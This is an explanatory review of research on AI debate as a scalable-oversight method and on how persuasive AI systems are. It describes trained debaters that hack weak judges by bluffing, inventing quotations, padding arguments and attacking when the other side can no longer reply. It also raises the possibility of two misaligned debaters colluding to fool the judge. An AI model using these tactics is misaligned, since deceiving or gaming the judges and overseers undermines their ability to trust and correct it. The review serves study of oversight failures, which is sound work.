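In preliminary experiments Bob could write as much as he liked. His critiques grew much longer, and he soon won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards longer ones. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins whatever she writes, her reward no longer depends much on whether she is right. According to the team's blog post about the paper, Bob also has a built-in advantage, because he can tailor his critique to her solution, while her solution has to survive any critique he might think of.

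The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing Bob's reward if he went over. All three limits worked about equally well, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Bob could reason privately for as long as he wanted, so he might find such an error and still be unable to make the judge understand it. The DeepMind team thinks debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

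Another experiment tested whether Bob would do better if he had a reason to be truthful. The researchers kept Alice fixed and trained only Bob, this time using the correct answers. When they rewarded him for judging her solutions himself, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for leading the judge to the right verdict, which meant supporting Alice whenever she was right, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts may have been too inconsistent for him to learn from.

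This could limit how much debate can achieve. Elasky and colleagues also saw some judges fail to check a critic's claims, which could limit it too.

### Giving Alice a reply

The DeepMind team also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This left it little chance of solving the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debaters. Alice quickly learned to hack this judge when she trained alone. Training with Bob slowed the hacking, and letting her reply to his critique slowed it further. With the reply, she became almost as accurate as she had with the normal judge and no reply. A reply had not helped the normal judge in preliminary experiments, probably because its verdicts were already reliable.

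Bob often bluffed in front of the weakened judge, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. When Alice could reply, she used capital letters and accused him in turn, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and her opening solutions were better.

### When the critic hacks the judge anyway

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) had more trouble with a similar game in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Their solver and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B, and their main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Training with a critic made the solver more accurate than training without one, but less accurate than rewarding correct answers directly.

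But in the longer version of the game, where the critic spoke twice, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything in strong language. It often agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge showed the same pattern, but more gradually.

The solver's accuracy kept rising even as the judge got worse. Perhaps the judge still rejected correct solutions slightly less often than wrong ones. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, so a small difference in reward could be enough to learn from.

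Wells and colleagues blame the debate's rules. The critic gained only when the judge rejected a solution, and it always spoke last. They suggest penalizing critiques that the solver can show to be baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Another possible reason is that each turn could be several hundred words long, while DeepMind's critics were limited to 150.

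The problems were also easier. According to the DeepMind team, the Qwen model could already solve most of them, so the researchers had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Wells and colleagues present their results as an illustration because they ran each set-up only once and spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the comparison prompts.

### Does the critic need training too?

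Training runs are expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) used best-of-N selection in place of training in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*. They sampled many solutions from a model and kept the one the judge rated highest. Like training, this favors whatever convinces the judge, but it leaves the model unchanged. To imitate a trained critic, they sampled many critiques of each solution and kept the most damaging one.

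For example, a judge might give a wrong solution a 90% chance of being correct and a right one 80%. Without a critic, the wrong solution would be chosen. If the most damaging critiques lowered these figures to 30% and 70%, the right one would be chosen.

Gould and colleagues used 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main debater and weaker open models as judges. On the programming problems and proofs, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval eventually made the answers worse. Adding a critic reduced this effect. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

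Choosing the most damaging critique, however, worked no better on average than using an ordinary one, although the experiment could have missed a small benefit. If this held for real training, developers could train the solver against a fixed critic, because the contest between two improving opponents, which is central to the original proposal, would add little.

The DeepMind team came to the opposite conclusion. In its preliminary experiments, training with a fixed critic gave results similar to or worse than training without one. The two findings may be compatible, because best-of-N selection works on one question at a time and can't carry a trick from one problem to the next, as Alice seems to have done in DeepMind's experiments. A fixed critic might be good enough until the solver learns such a trick. Gould and colleagues also say that their questions may have been too easy, or their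 selection too weak, for a better critic to make a difference. Settling the matter would take long training runs against both kinds of critic.

In *When Debate Fails* (2026), which Li and colleagues didn't mention in their review of earlier work, Guan and Hou also tried to train language models in a prover-estimator game. The tasks required reasoning about long texts and had checkable answers. Guan and Hou carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but they report that the incentives were still misaligned. Their game has competing provers and an estimator that evaluates them, so it may differ slightly from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, in which the estimator is one of the two debaters.

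### From mathematics to human judges and contested questions

None of these experiments put a trained debater in front of a human judge, and people have different weaknesses from language models. If developers trained debaters on predicted human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed, the debaters could exploit errors in the predictions as well as errors in human judgment. Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that some tricks would carry over to people. They trained a programming model on two simple automatic tests per problem, and its faulty programs then got past human checkers who wrote their own tests.

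The DeepMind team expects AI to do most of the judging anyway, with each generation of models helping to train the next while people write the rules and audit the results. Its experiment resembles that arrangement fairly closely. But the judge and the debaters were closely related models, and a judge might fail in other ways if the debaters were much more capable than it was.

Contested questions are a bigger obstacle. In mathematics, a critic can prove that a wrong final answer is wrong. On a question of policy or values, the judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that only sounds plausible. The researchers would also lose their way of noticing that something had gone wrong. The DeepMind team knew that Bob's critiques needed a limit partly because it could see Alice's accuracy collapse. For tasks without known answers, the team suggests comparing the results with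 the verdicts of a more powerful model, but that model could miss the same errors as the judge.

Debate training also depends on both debaters trying to win. The DeepMind team warns that two systems with bad aims could cooperate to fool the judge instead. It hopes to avoid this by starting with models that don't yet have such aims and training them in a way that discourages cooperation.

The purpose of the debate matters too. The DeepMind blog post compares Bob to a highly motivated defense attorney and accepts that he may lie, because developers will keep only Alice's opening answer. This makes sense for training Alice, but less sense when a person reads the debate to make up her own mind, since she would have to deal with Bob's bluffs and exaggerations herself.

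## How far can persuasion pull a judge away from the evidence?

A person who reads a debate faces two skilled persuaders, but researchers know much more about how people respond to one. In the largest experiments so far, an AI system tried to change people's minds in a private conversation with no opponent, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. The results show how much persuasion an opponent would have to counter.

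### How persuasive are AI systems?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes, and people rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. A typical set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

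Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point in every test. Bigger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points. Choosing among candidate replies made more difference for some models. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had it pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Gould and colleagues used the same best-of-N method in their debates, but they selected for the judge's verdict instead of a change in a person's opinion.

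*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, the winners of an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

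The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat about something non-political.

| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

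When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about a single conversation with a chatbot but less so about debate, because a judge gives her verdict as soon as the debate ends.

### Is it the facts that persuade people?

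In both sets of experiments, the number of checkable claims best predicted persuasion. The 2025 study tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could.

AI's lead over people seems to come mostly from how much it writes. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI systems produced 294 words in less than a second, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

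This might help debate work, since the side that is right should have more facts available. Conversations full of facts can correct false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which talking to an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But they also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others, which found that language models can persuade people to adopt such beliefs.

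Accuracy tended to fall as models became more persuasive. Another model, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 study as accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to rely on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive set-ups made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average set-up made fewer than six, 16% of them inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

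The false claims don't seem to explain why these models were persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model in the 2025 study to use made-up information, and it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. Among set-ups with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. The false claims look like a by-product of pushing a model to produce as many factual claims as it can.

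People hardly noticed the false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them. So when nobody argues back, a true claim has little advantage over a false one. Irving and colleagues' conjecture that lies are harder to defend than to refute could still hold, because nobody in these conversations was trying to refute the claims.

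Word limits, such as the 100 words per turn in Carro and colleagues' debates, should reduce the advantage of making many claims. But an opponent with 100 words also can't correct six false claims, and has to choose which to answer. Refuting one is enough if the whole argument depends on it, but if each claim adds a little support of its own, the other five will still have some effect on the judge.

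These experiments can't show whether persuasion led anyone away from the evidence, because most political questions have no established correct answer. Someone who moved 13 points may have done so because they learned something.

### Rhetoric in debates with a known answer

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One language model accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Each debater had three turns to set out facts from the story, make its accusation and reply to the other side. It could interpret the evidence but not invent any. The judges were 369 people who hadn't read the story. Each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

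The researchers also produced versions of each debate in which one side's speeches appealed to a known weakness in human judgment:

- anchoring, which is giving too much weight to whatever one hears first
- verbosity bias, which is preferring longer arguments
- pro-jargon bias, which is treating technical language as a sign of expertise
- fallacy oversight, which is failing to notice bad logic

Half of these versions helped the side accusing the culprit, and the other half helped the side accusing the innocent suspect. Including the four originals, there were 68 debates.

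On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Judges sided with the debater who spoke first 67% of the time when its own speeches were manipulated, and 50% of the time when its opponent's were. Moving the manipulation from one side to the other therefore changed the result by about 17 points, and the reported shift is half of that.

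The estimates for the four weaknesses ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The experiment had too few judges for each weakness to show which ones work.

Before showing the manipulated debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six AI models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away from it, and they rewrote the others until they passed. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of such rhetoric when it hasn't been selected this way. But training would also select for whatever works on the judge.

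The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches and left the other side's as they were in the original debate, so the opponent had no chance to respond to the manipulation. In a real debate, Bob could have said that Alice was hiding a weak case behind legal jargon. The experiment also had no condition in which one debater spoke alone, so it can't show whether having an opponent made people easier or harder to mislead.

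Some evidence suggests that pointing out the rhetoric would have helped. After giving their verdicts, judges said which side they thought had argued in a biased way. The 88 people who identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people may be reluctant to call a side biased when they have just chosen it, which could also explain the difference.

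The judges also had little idea who was guilty. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about half the time overall. People who are so unsure are probably easier to sway than people with good evidence in front of them. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to an advantage for the first speaker. However, the order of the two sides was fixed within each story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the first pair may just have been easier.

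None of the 68 debates tested what would happen if both sides used the same techniques, as two debaters trained by self-play presumably would. If the techniques helped both sides equally, they might largely cancel out, but the judge would then have to find the evidence in two padded, jargon-filled speeches instead of one.

### Mistakes that a debater can plan around

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because a debater can predict them. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that such mistakes could let dishonest debaters win. In a February 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us*, Voudouris explained that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots.

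For example, suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease. A test detects every case, but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. If 1,000 people take the test, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 2% chance of being ill, but it is easy to think the chance is 95%.

Suppose Alice defends the false claim that a patient who tested positive is almost certainly ill. She builds an argument in which every step is sound except one, and the conclusion depends on that one. Bob finds the error and points to it. The judge examines the step, thinks it is correct and rules for Alice. The false claim wins even though Bob did his job and the protocol worked as intended. Asking the same judge again wouldn't help, because she would make the same mistake.

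Such blind spots can matter even if they are rare. Suppose a judge gets only 1% of questions systematically wrong. A question chosen at random would rarely hit a blind spot. But suppose Alice can arrange her argument in 100 ways, each ending in a different question for the judge to settle, and the blind spots fall among those questions at random. The chance that at least one arrangement ends in a blind spot is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If Alice can predict the judge's answers, she will choose that arrangement.

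In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) sketched a partial solution that would let debate tolerate errors on a small share of questions, even if nobody knows in advance which ones. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide what share of errors to assume. This is hard to answer because people would have to estimate how often they make mistakes they don't notice.

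### Would a jury be harder to mislead?

Voudouris proposes replacing the single judge with a jury as a partial remedy. In his analysis, a jury helps when its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can make matters worse when they share the same biases.

If seven jurors are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right 87% of the time.

Suppose the jurors are still right 70% of the time on average, but some questions mislead most people. Four out of five questions are ordinary, and each juror gets them right 80% of the time. The fifth is like the question about the medical test, and each juror gets it right only 30% of the time.

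| Kind of question | One juror is right | A majority of seven is right |
|---|---|---|
| Every question equally hard | 70% | 87% |
| Ordinary | 80% | 97% |
| Misleading | 30% | 13% |
| Four ordinary questions to one misleading | 70% | 80% |

With the mixture of questions, the jury still does better than a single juror, though by less. But that assumes nobody chooses the questions. If a dishonest debater can make every debate depend on a misleading question, the jury will be right only 13% of the time, less than half as often as a juror judging alone. The other jurors almost always outvote the few who understand the medical test.

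Making the jury larger would make this worse. The jury would need a majority of members who make different mistakes, such as people who have studied statistics. Alternatively, jurors could discuss the question first, so that one who understood it could explain it to the others. But discussion can also lead jurors to abandon a correct answer, as panels of identical AI judges did in Carro and colleagues' experiments.

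*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much correlation costs. If each of K judges is wrong with probability ε, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

Without correlation between judges, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of judges. With a correlation of 0.5, seven judges reduce it only as much as 1.75 independent judges would, and no number of judges could reduce it more than two independent ones would.

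AI judges seem strongly correlated in practice. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries made up of copies of one model. Predictions that treated the jurors as independent were typically off by eight or nine percentage points, while predictions that allowed for correlation were off by less than one.

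People differ from one another more than copies of a model do, but those differences may not protect a jury from persuasion. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues divided listeners into 49 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, politics and personality. AI was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of them. The members of a diverse jury might still respond to a flood of facts in much the same way.

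### What can an opponent correct?

An opponent helps most when a debater states false facts or leaves out relevant ones. On her own, a listener can barely tell a false claim from a true one, and she can't notice a relevant fact that nobody mentions. Bob can point out both problems, but he can't make the judge believe him. If Alice and Bob disagree about what a study found, the judge needs to be able to look at the study, because otherwise she learns only that they disagree.

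The judge also has to be willing to check the evidence. *When does debate help a weak judge* recommends that developers find out, before using debate to train a model, whether the judge treats a criticism as a reason to check something or simply as testimony.

Bob may also be able to correct an error in reasoning if he has room to explain it. He could ask the judge to imagine 1,000 people taking the medical test and count how many are ill, which would probably persuade some judges. He can't do this in a protocol where the judge sees only the disputed step and answers yes or no, so the protocols that save the most human effort may also be the most exposed to systematic errors.

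A judge can make errors that no opponent, however honest and capable, can correct. If the judge misunderstands the correction in the same way as the original claim, repeating the correction won't help. If Alice's argument convinces the judge that nothing Bob says is worth hearing, Bob can't undo that by saying more. The same is true if the judge favors whoever speaks first or writes more. A good reply doesn't change who spoke first, and a longer one only exploits the judge's preference for length.

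Changing the rules, as experimenters do with word limits and simultaneous turns, may work better for errors like these. Liu and colleagues suggest giving people a checklist, a method borrowed from research on courtroom judges, so that they have to consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide. Their data give some reason to try this. Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on the physical evidence named the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. However, the first group may have been better at detective stories, and nobody has yet tested whether telling other judges to focus on the physical evidence would help.

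## How can persuasion stop people who distrust each other from deliberating?

A judge in a debate has no stake in the answer, and the rules give her a second expert who will attack whatever the first one says. Two people trying to settle their own dispute, like Alice and Bob in Christiano's 2021 post, have neither advantage. AI systems can compete on Alice and Bob's behalf, but the two still have to talk to each other.

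A reader commenting on the post asked how Alice could know whether Bob, or the AI system he sends in his place, is deliberating in good faith or trying to manipulate her. The reader worried that persuasion could become powerful enough to block deliberation.

### How distrust could end the conversation

Suppose Alice and Bob own neighboring farms on the same river. Bob says a shared reservoir would give both farms more water in dry years. Alice doesn't know enough about rivers to check this herself.

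Bob wants the reservoir, so he has a reason to leave out whatever counts against it, or to play on Alice's fear of drought. Alice knows this. If she also knows that Bob's AI system can make a convincing case for almost anything, she learns very little from a convincing case and gives it less weight. If she doubts that she can resist a bad argument, she may decide not to listen to him at all. Bob has the same problem whenever Alice has something to tell him.

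This can happen even when both of them are honest. Bob may be sincere, and right about the reservoir, and still have no way to show Alice that he is.

The reader who raised the problem thought that small communities whose members trusted one another could still deliberate, but that mistrust would keep them from sharing what they learned with everyone else. To an outsider, a group that had found the right answer to a difficult question would look much like a group with a very good persuader.

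Christiano pointed out that the possibility of manipulation also gives Alice and Bob a reason to hurry. Whoever has the more capable AI system may be able to manipulate the other, so each wants to get ahead. In their hurry, they might rely on AI systems before they know whether they can trust them.

### Why an obedient AI system is not enough

Intent alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what their users want, doesn't solve this problem, because Bob may want to manipulate Alice. Even if he doesn't, she can't verify that, because she sees only the argument his system produces, not the instructions he gave it.

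Alice's own AI system might not protect her either. Another comment on Christiano's post pointed out that others can target a user's intentions. If Bob talks Alice into wanting the reservoir, her system will help her build it. In a complicated situation, she may also have no settled intention for the system to follow. She would have to deliberate to form one, but the system was supposed to protect her deliberation from the competition.

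### What is an argument worth if the speaker may be lying?

This example uses invented numbers to show how distrust weakens an argument. Alice starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Bob's claim about the reservoir is true. If Bob is sincere, he has a compelling argument for it 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. If he is manipulative, his AI system always gives him one.

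Let *t* be the probability that Alice gives to Bob being sincere. When she hears a compelling argument, Bayes' rule says that her belief in the claim should become

(1 − 0.2*t*) / (2 − *t*)

The second column of the table gives the results. The third shows what would happen if lying were harder, so that a manipulative Bob found a compelling argument for 80% of true claims but only 40% of false ones.

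| Alice's trust that Bob is sincere | Her belief if a manipulator always has a compelling argument | Her belief if lying is harder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 75% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% | 73% |
| 10% | 52% | 68% |

Alice can learn a good deal from someone she thinks is probably manipulative if lying is harder than telling the truth, but almost nothing if a manipulator can argue equally well for anything. A more capable persuader can therefore make distrust much more harmful, even if no one becomes less honest.

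Sincerity would not help much if honest people used the same tools as dishonest ones. Suppose Bob sincerely believes his claim and asks his AI system to argue for it as well as it can, but the system can make a compelling case whether the claim is true or false. Alice could trust his sincerity completely and still have no reason to move from 50% confidence in the claim.

Good arguments also make Alice more suspicious. In the original example, a manipulative Bob always has a compelling argument, while a sincere Bob has one only half the time overall. If Alice starts with 50% trust in him, one compelling argument should lower it to 33%. If he makes two more about unrelated claims, and she can't check any of them, her trust should fall to 20% and then 11%. Bob could prove his sincerity only by sometimes admitting that he had no good argument.

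### Why would anyone refuse to listen?

If listening to an argument takes no time or effort, an ideal reasoner never expects to be worse off for hearing it, because she can give it exactly the weight it deserves, even if that is hardly any.

Suppose Alice would gain $10,000 from the reservoir if Bob's claim is true and lose $20,000 if it is false. She should agree to build only if she is more than two-thirds sure the claim is true. If she has 90% trust in Bob, a compelling argument from him makes her 75% sure, so she agrees. If he has no compelling argument, she declines. Being willing to listen gains her about $1,300 on average.

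With 50% trust, the argument raises her belief only to 60%, so she correctly declines to build, and listening has neither helped nor hurt her. But suppose she can't discount the argument, and it convinces her as much as it would if she were certain Bob was sincere. Her belief rises to 80%, she agrees to build, and listening costs her $1,500 on average, so she would have done better to refuse to hear him.

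Refusal therefore makes sense for someone who knows that a skilled persuader will move her further than he should. An ideal reasoner might also refuse if listening took too much time, since an argument is worth less to her when she trusts the speaker less. Some evidence suggests that people are in the first position. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, listeners felt that they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. But people who refuse to listen also miss sound arguments.

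The example treats an argument as either compelling or not as a whole. Real arguments contain statements that Alice may be able to check, and once she has checked a fact, it doesn't matter who told her. Distrust should therefore harm deliberation most where checking is hardest. A comment on a 2021 essay about AI persuasion gave philosophy as an example. Asking people whether an argument persuaded them is as easy in philosophy as in any other field, but people agree little about what would make the argument correct. The same is true of many questions about what people should want, which are among those Christiano wanted people to have time to think about.

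### When people disagree about whom to trust

Alice's trust in Bob affects how she interprets everything he tells her. *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) argues that background assumptions like this explain why reasonable people can hear the same evidence and still disagree.

Their simplest model has three parts: a piece of evidence, a background assumption such as "the source is reliable", and the claim in dispute. The evidence affects belief in the claim only through the assumption. If two listeners differ only in how likely they think the assumption is, then after hearing the evidence

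gap in belief about the claim = δ × gap in belief about the assumption

where δ is the probability of the claim if the assumption is true minus its probability if the assumption is false.

Suppose Bob's claim is 90% likely to be true if he is a reliable source and 50% likely if he isn't, so that δ is 0.4. After he has spoken, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that he is reliable, and Carol, an old friend of his, thinks there is an 80% chance. Alice should then be 58% sure of the claim and Carol 82% sure. The difference of 24 points comes entirely from their views of Bob. If Alice came to see him more as Carol does, they would agree more about the reservoir too, even if neither learned anything new about rivers. (The paper says that a smaller initial gap in trust reduces the final disagreement in proportion. That is only roughly true, because Bayes' rule isn't linear.)

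Freeborn and colleagues apply this to a US Senate hearing in September 2018. Christine Blasey Ford testified that Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee, had sexually assaulted her, and he denied it. Before the hearing, 42% of people in a national poll were unsure whom to believe. Days later only 22% were unsure, but 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. The paper doesn't give figures by party from before the hearing, so some of this gap may already have existed.

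They also searched 3,051 discussions from r/ChangeMyView for ways people overcome such differences. On this online forum, people post an opinion and invite others to change it. People award a mark called a delta to a reply that changes their mind. A language model labelled the tactics in each reply, and the researchers tested which tactics predicted a delta.

Conceding a point was the best predictor of success, followed by showing empathy. Challenging the other person's assumptions and deflecting attention predicted failure, as did using logic and evidence, though more weakly. In one discussion, a user argued that a well-paid but unpleasant job was better than an enjoyable job with lower pay. A reply that began by criticizing this reasoning failed. The reply that succeeded first agreed that more money makes people happier up to a point, then argued that it matters less after that.

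These are only correlations. The researchers had not yet accounted for the topic or the length of the replies, and had checked the model's labels by hand for only 200 replies. The weak result for evidence contrasts with the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which facts and evidence were the most persuasive strategy. Forum users may have reacted badly to people who gave evidence without first showing that they understood the original opinion. Freeborn and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind but don't claim to have proved it.

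People on this forum have also chosen to discuss their opinions in good faith, unlike many people who distrust each other. If concessions work because they suggest good faith, a manipulator has a reason to fake them. An AI system could easily write sympathetic replies that concede every point its user doesn't care about. Once Alice knew this, Bob's concessions would reassure her much less, and he would lose one of his few ways to show he was sincere.

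### Isolated groups

Beth Barnes, who ran the debate experiments on physics questions with Christiano, considered where this could lead in a 2021 essay that drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. Many groups want to spread their ideology and keep their members committed to it. They don't fully succeed, partly because children don't always adopt their parents' beliefs and some followers drift away. Barnes thought highly persuasive AI could remove many of these obstacles. The groups that tried hardest to spread their ideologies would then have a greater advantage, and it would matter less whether those ideologies were true.

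People would also have more reason to protect themselves and their children from other groups' AI systems by allowing only material that fitted their own beliefs. In the extreme case, Barnes expected either stable authoritarian rule or completely isolated ideological groups that were bad at cooperating. Christiano's reader feared a similar outcome, but Barnes's groups needn't be small or especially thoughtful.

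A commenter on the essay argued that nothing so extreme was necessary. The commenter imagined AI making censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective, without any new kind of chatbot. Ideologies with access to the technology could then grow while those without it shrank, and become more dogmatic. The commenter called for researchers to measure how the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda were changing.

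Isolation might matter little if each group eventually corrected its own mistakes. Christiano and Wei Dai disagreed about how likely this was. Wei Dai, whose earlier comments had largely inspired the part of Christiano's post about persuasion, expected the future to lose more than half of its potential value to bad deliberation. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through mistakes that are harder to avoid. Both estimates cover every kind of bad deliberation, not just the effects of persuasion.

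Wei Dai suspected that people reason as well as they do partly because of competition. He said modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies that adopted them could conquer others or avoid being conquered. Without such pressure, he thought, standards might drift like fashions in clothing, since people often use beliefs to show which group they belong to. Christiano agreed that competition is a useful check on bad thinking, but saw little evidence that societies get permanently worse at reasoning. Wei Dai accepted that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, but said he could already see a severe decline. For example, several people close to him had become certain that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen, and he couldn't talk them out of it.

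They also disagreed about whether people would eventually give up bad ideas. Christiano was more optimistic, but worried that people might use AI to make a mistaken view permanent before they could reconsider it. He thought this risk accounted for most of the first 10%. Neither man offered a calculation, so the figures mainly show how far apart their intuitions were. Christiano considered the whole problem about as important as AI alignment, and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment.

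### Reasons to doubt that persuasion will become so powerful

Barnes herself gave several reasons for doubt. She argued that people whom strangers could easily manipulate would have been at a disadvantage throughout human evolution, so we shouldn't expect short conversations with strangers to change people's behavior in important ways. She also found mixed evidence for the power of existing propaganda. For example, it wasn't clear whether social media made people more right-wing or left-wing. She thought most earlier warnings that society was losing its ability to tell what is true had been wrong.

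Existing propaganda may be weak because it can't give each person much individual attention. Barnes thought that friends and partners probably influence people much more, and that an AI companion, tutor or assistant might gain similar influence over months or years. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured large shifts in opinion, which suggests that even one short conversation can change people's views more than the evolutionary argument would predict, although most of the effect faded within months.

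Even if people evolved to be hard to manipulate, they may still deliberate badly. If they resist manipulation by ignoring those they don't trust, they avoid being fooled by Bob's lies but also don't learn what he knows.

Barnes estimated that the risk from persuasion was perhaps a tenth of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Christiano considered bad deliberation about as important as alignment, but he was counting many failures that don't involve AI persuasion. The two risks Barnes compared also overlap, since she thought large-scale persuasion might play a significant part in about a quarter of the scenarios that resemble a failure of alignment.

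### Do people discount what an AI system tells them?

Alice can become too suspicious to learn from Bob only if her suspicion makes his arguments less persuasive to her. Researchers have tested something similar by telling people that an AI system wrote a message.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, reports that people are often more sceptical of a message, and less persuaded by it, when they believe an AI system wrote it. In one experiment, people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know which was which. In another, people disliked vaccine messages more when a label attributed them to AI instead of a public health authority. But labels made little difference when the messages suited the reader's personality.

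Later experiments that measured changes in opinion found almost no effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label.

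The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Compared with the human label, the AI label reduced the effect by about one point, which could be due to chance. Older people, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. These results may differ from some earlier research because many of those studies asked people how credible or good a message was. Gallegos and colleagues note that such ratings don't always match how much a message changes people's minds.

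We can't infer much about Alice and Bob from this experiment. The label identified the message's writer and described them as an expert, but didn't suggest that they intended to manipulate anyone. The researchers also chose issues on which most people had no strong opinion, whereas people who distrust each other often disagree strongly.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the effect of revealing a chatbot's intent to persuade. In July 2026, 1,500 people in the UK talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers had instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide its goal. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same notice together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its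 goal. The chatbot had no information about which notice, if any, each person had seen.

| What people saw | Average change in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| Notice that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
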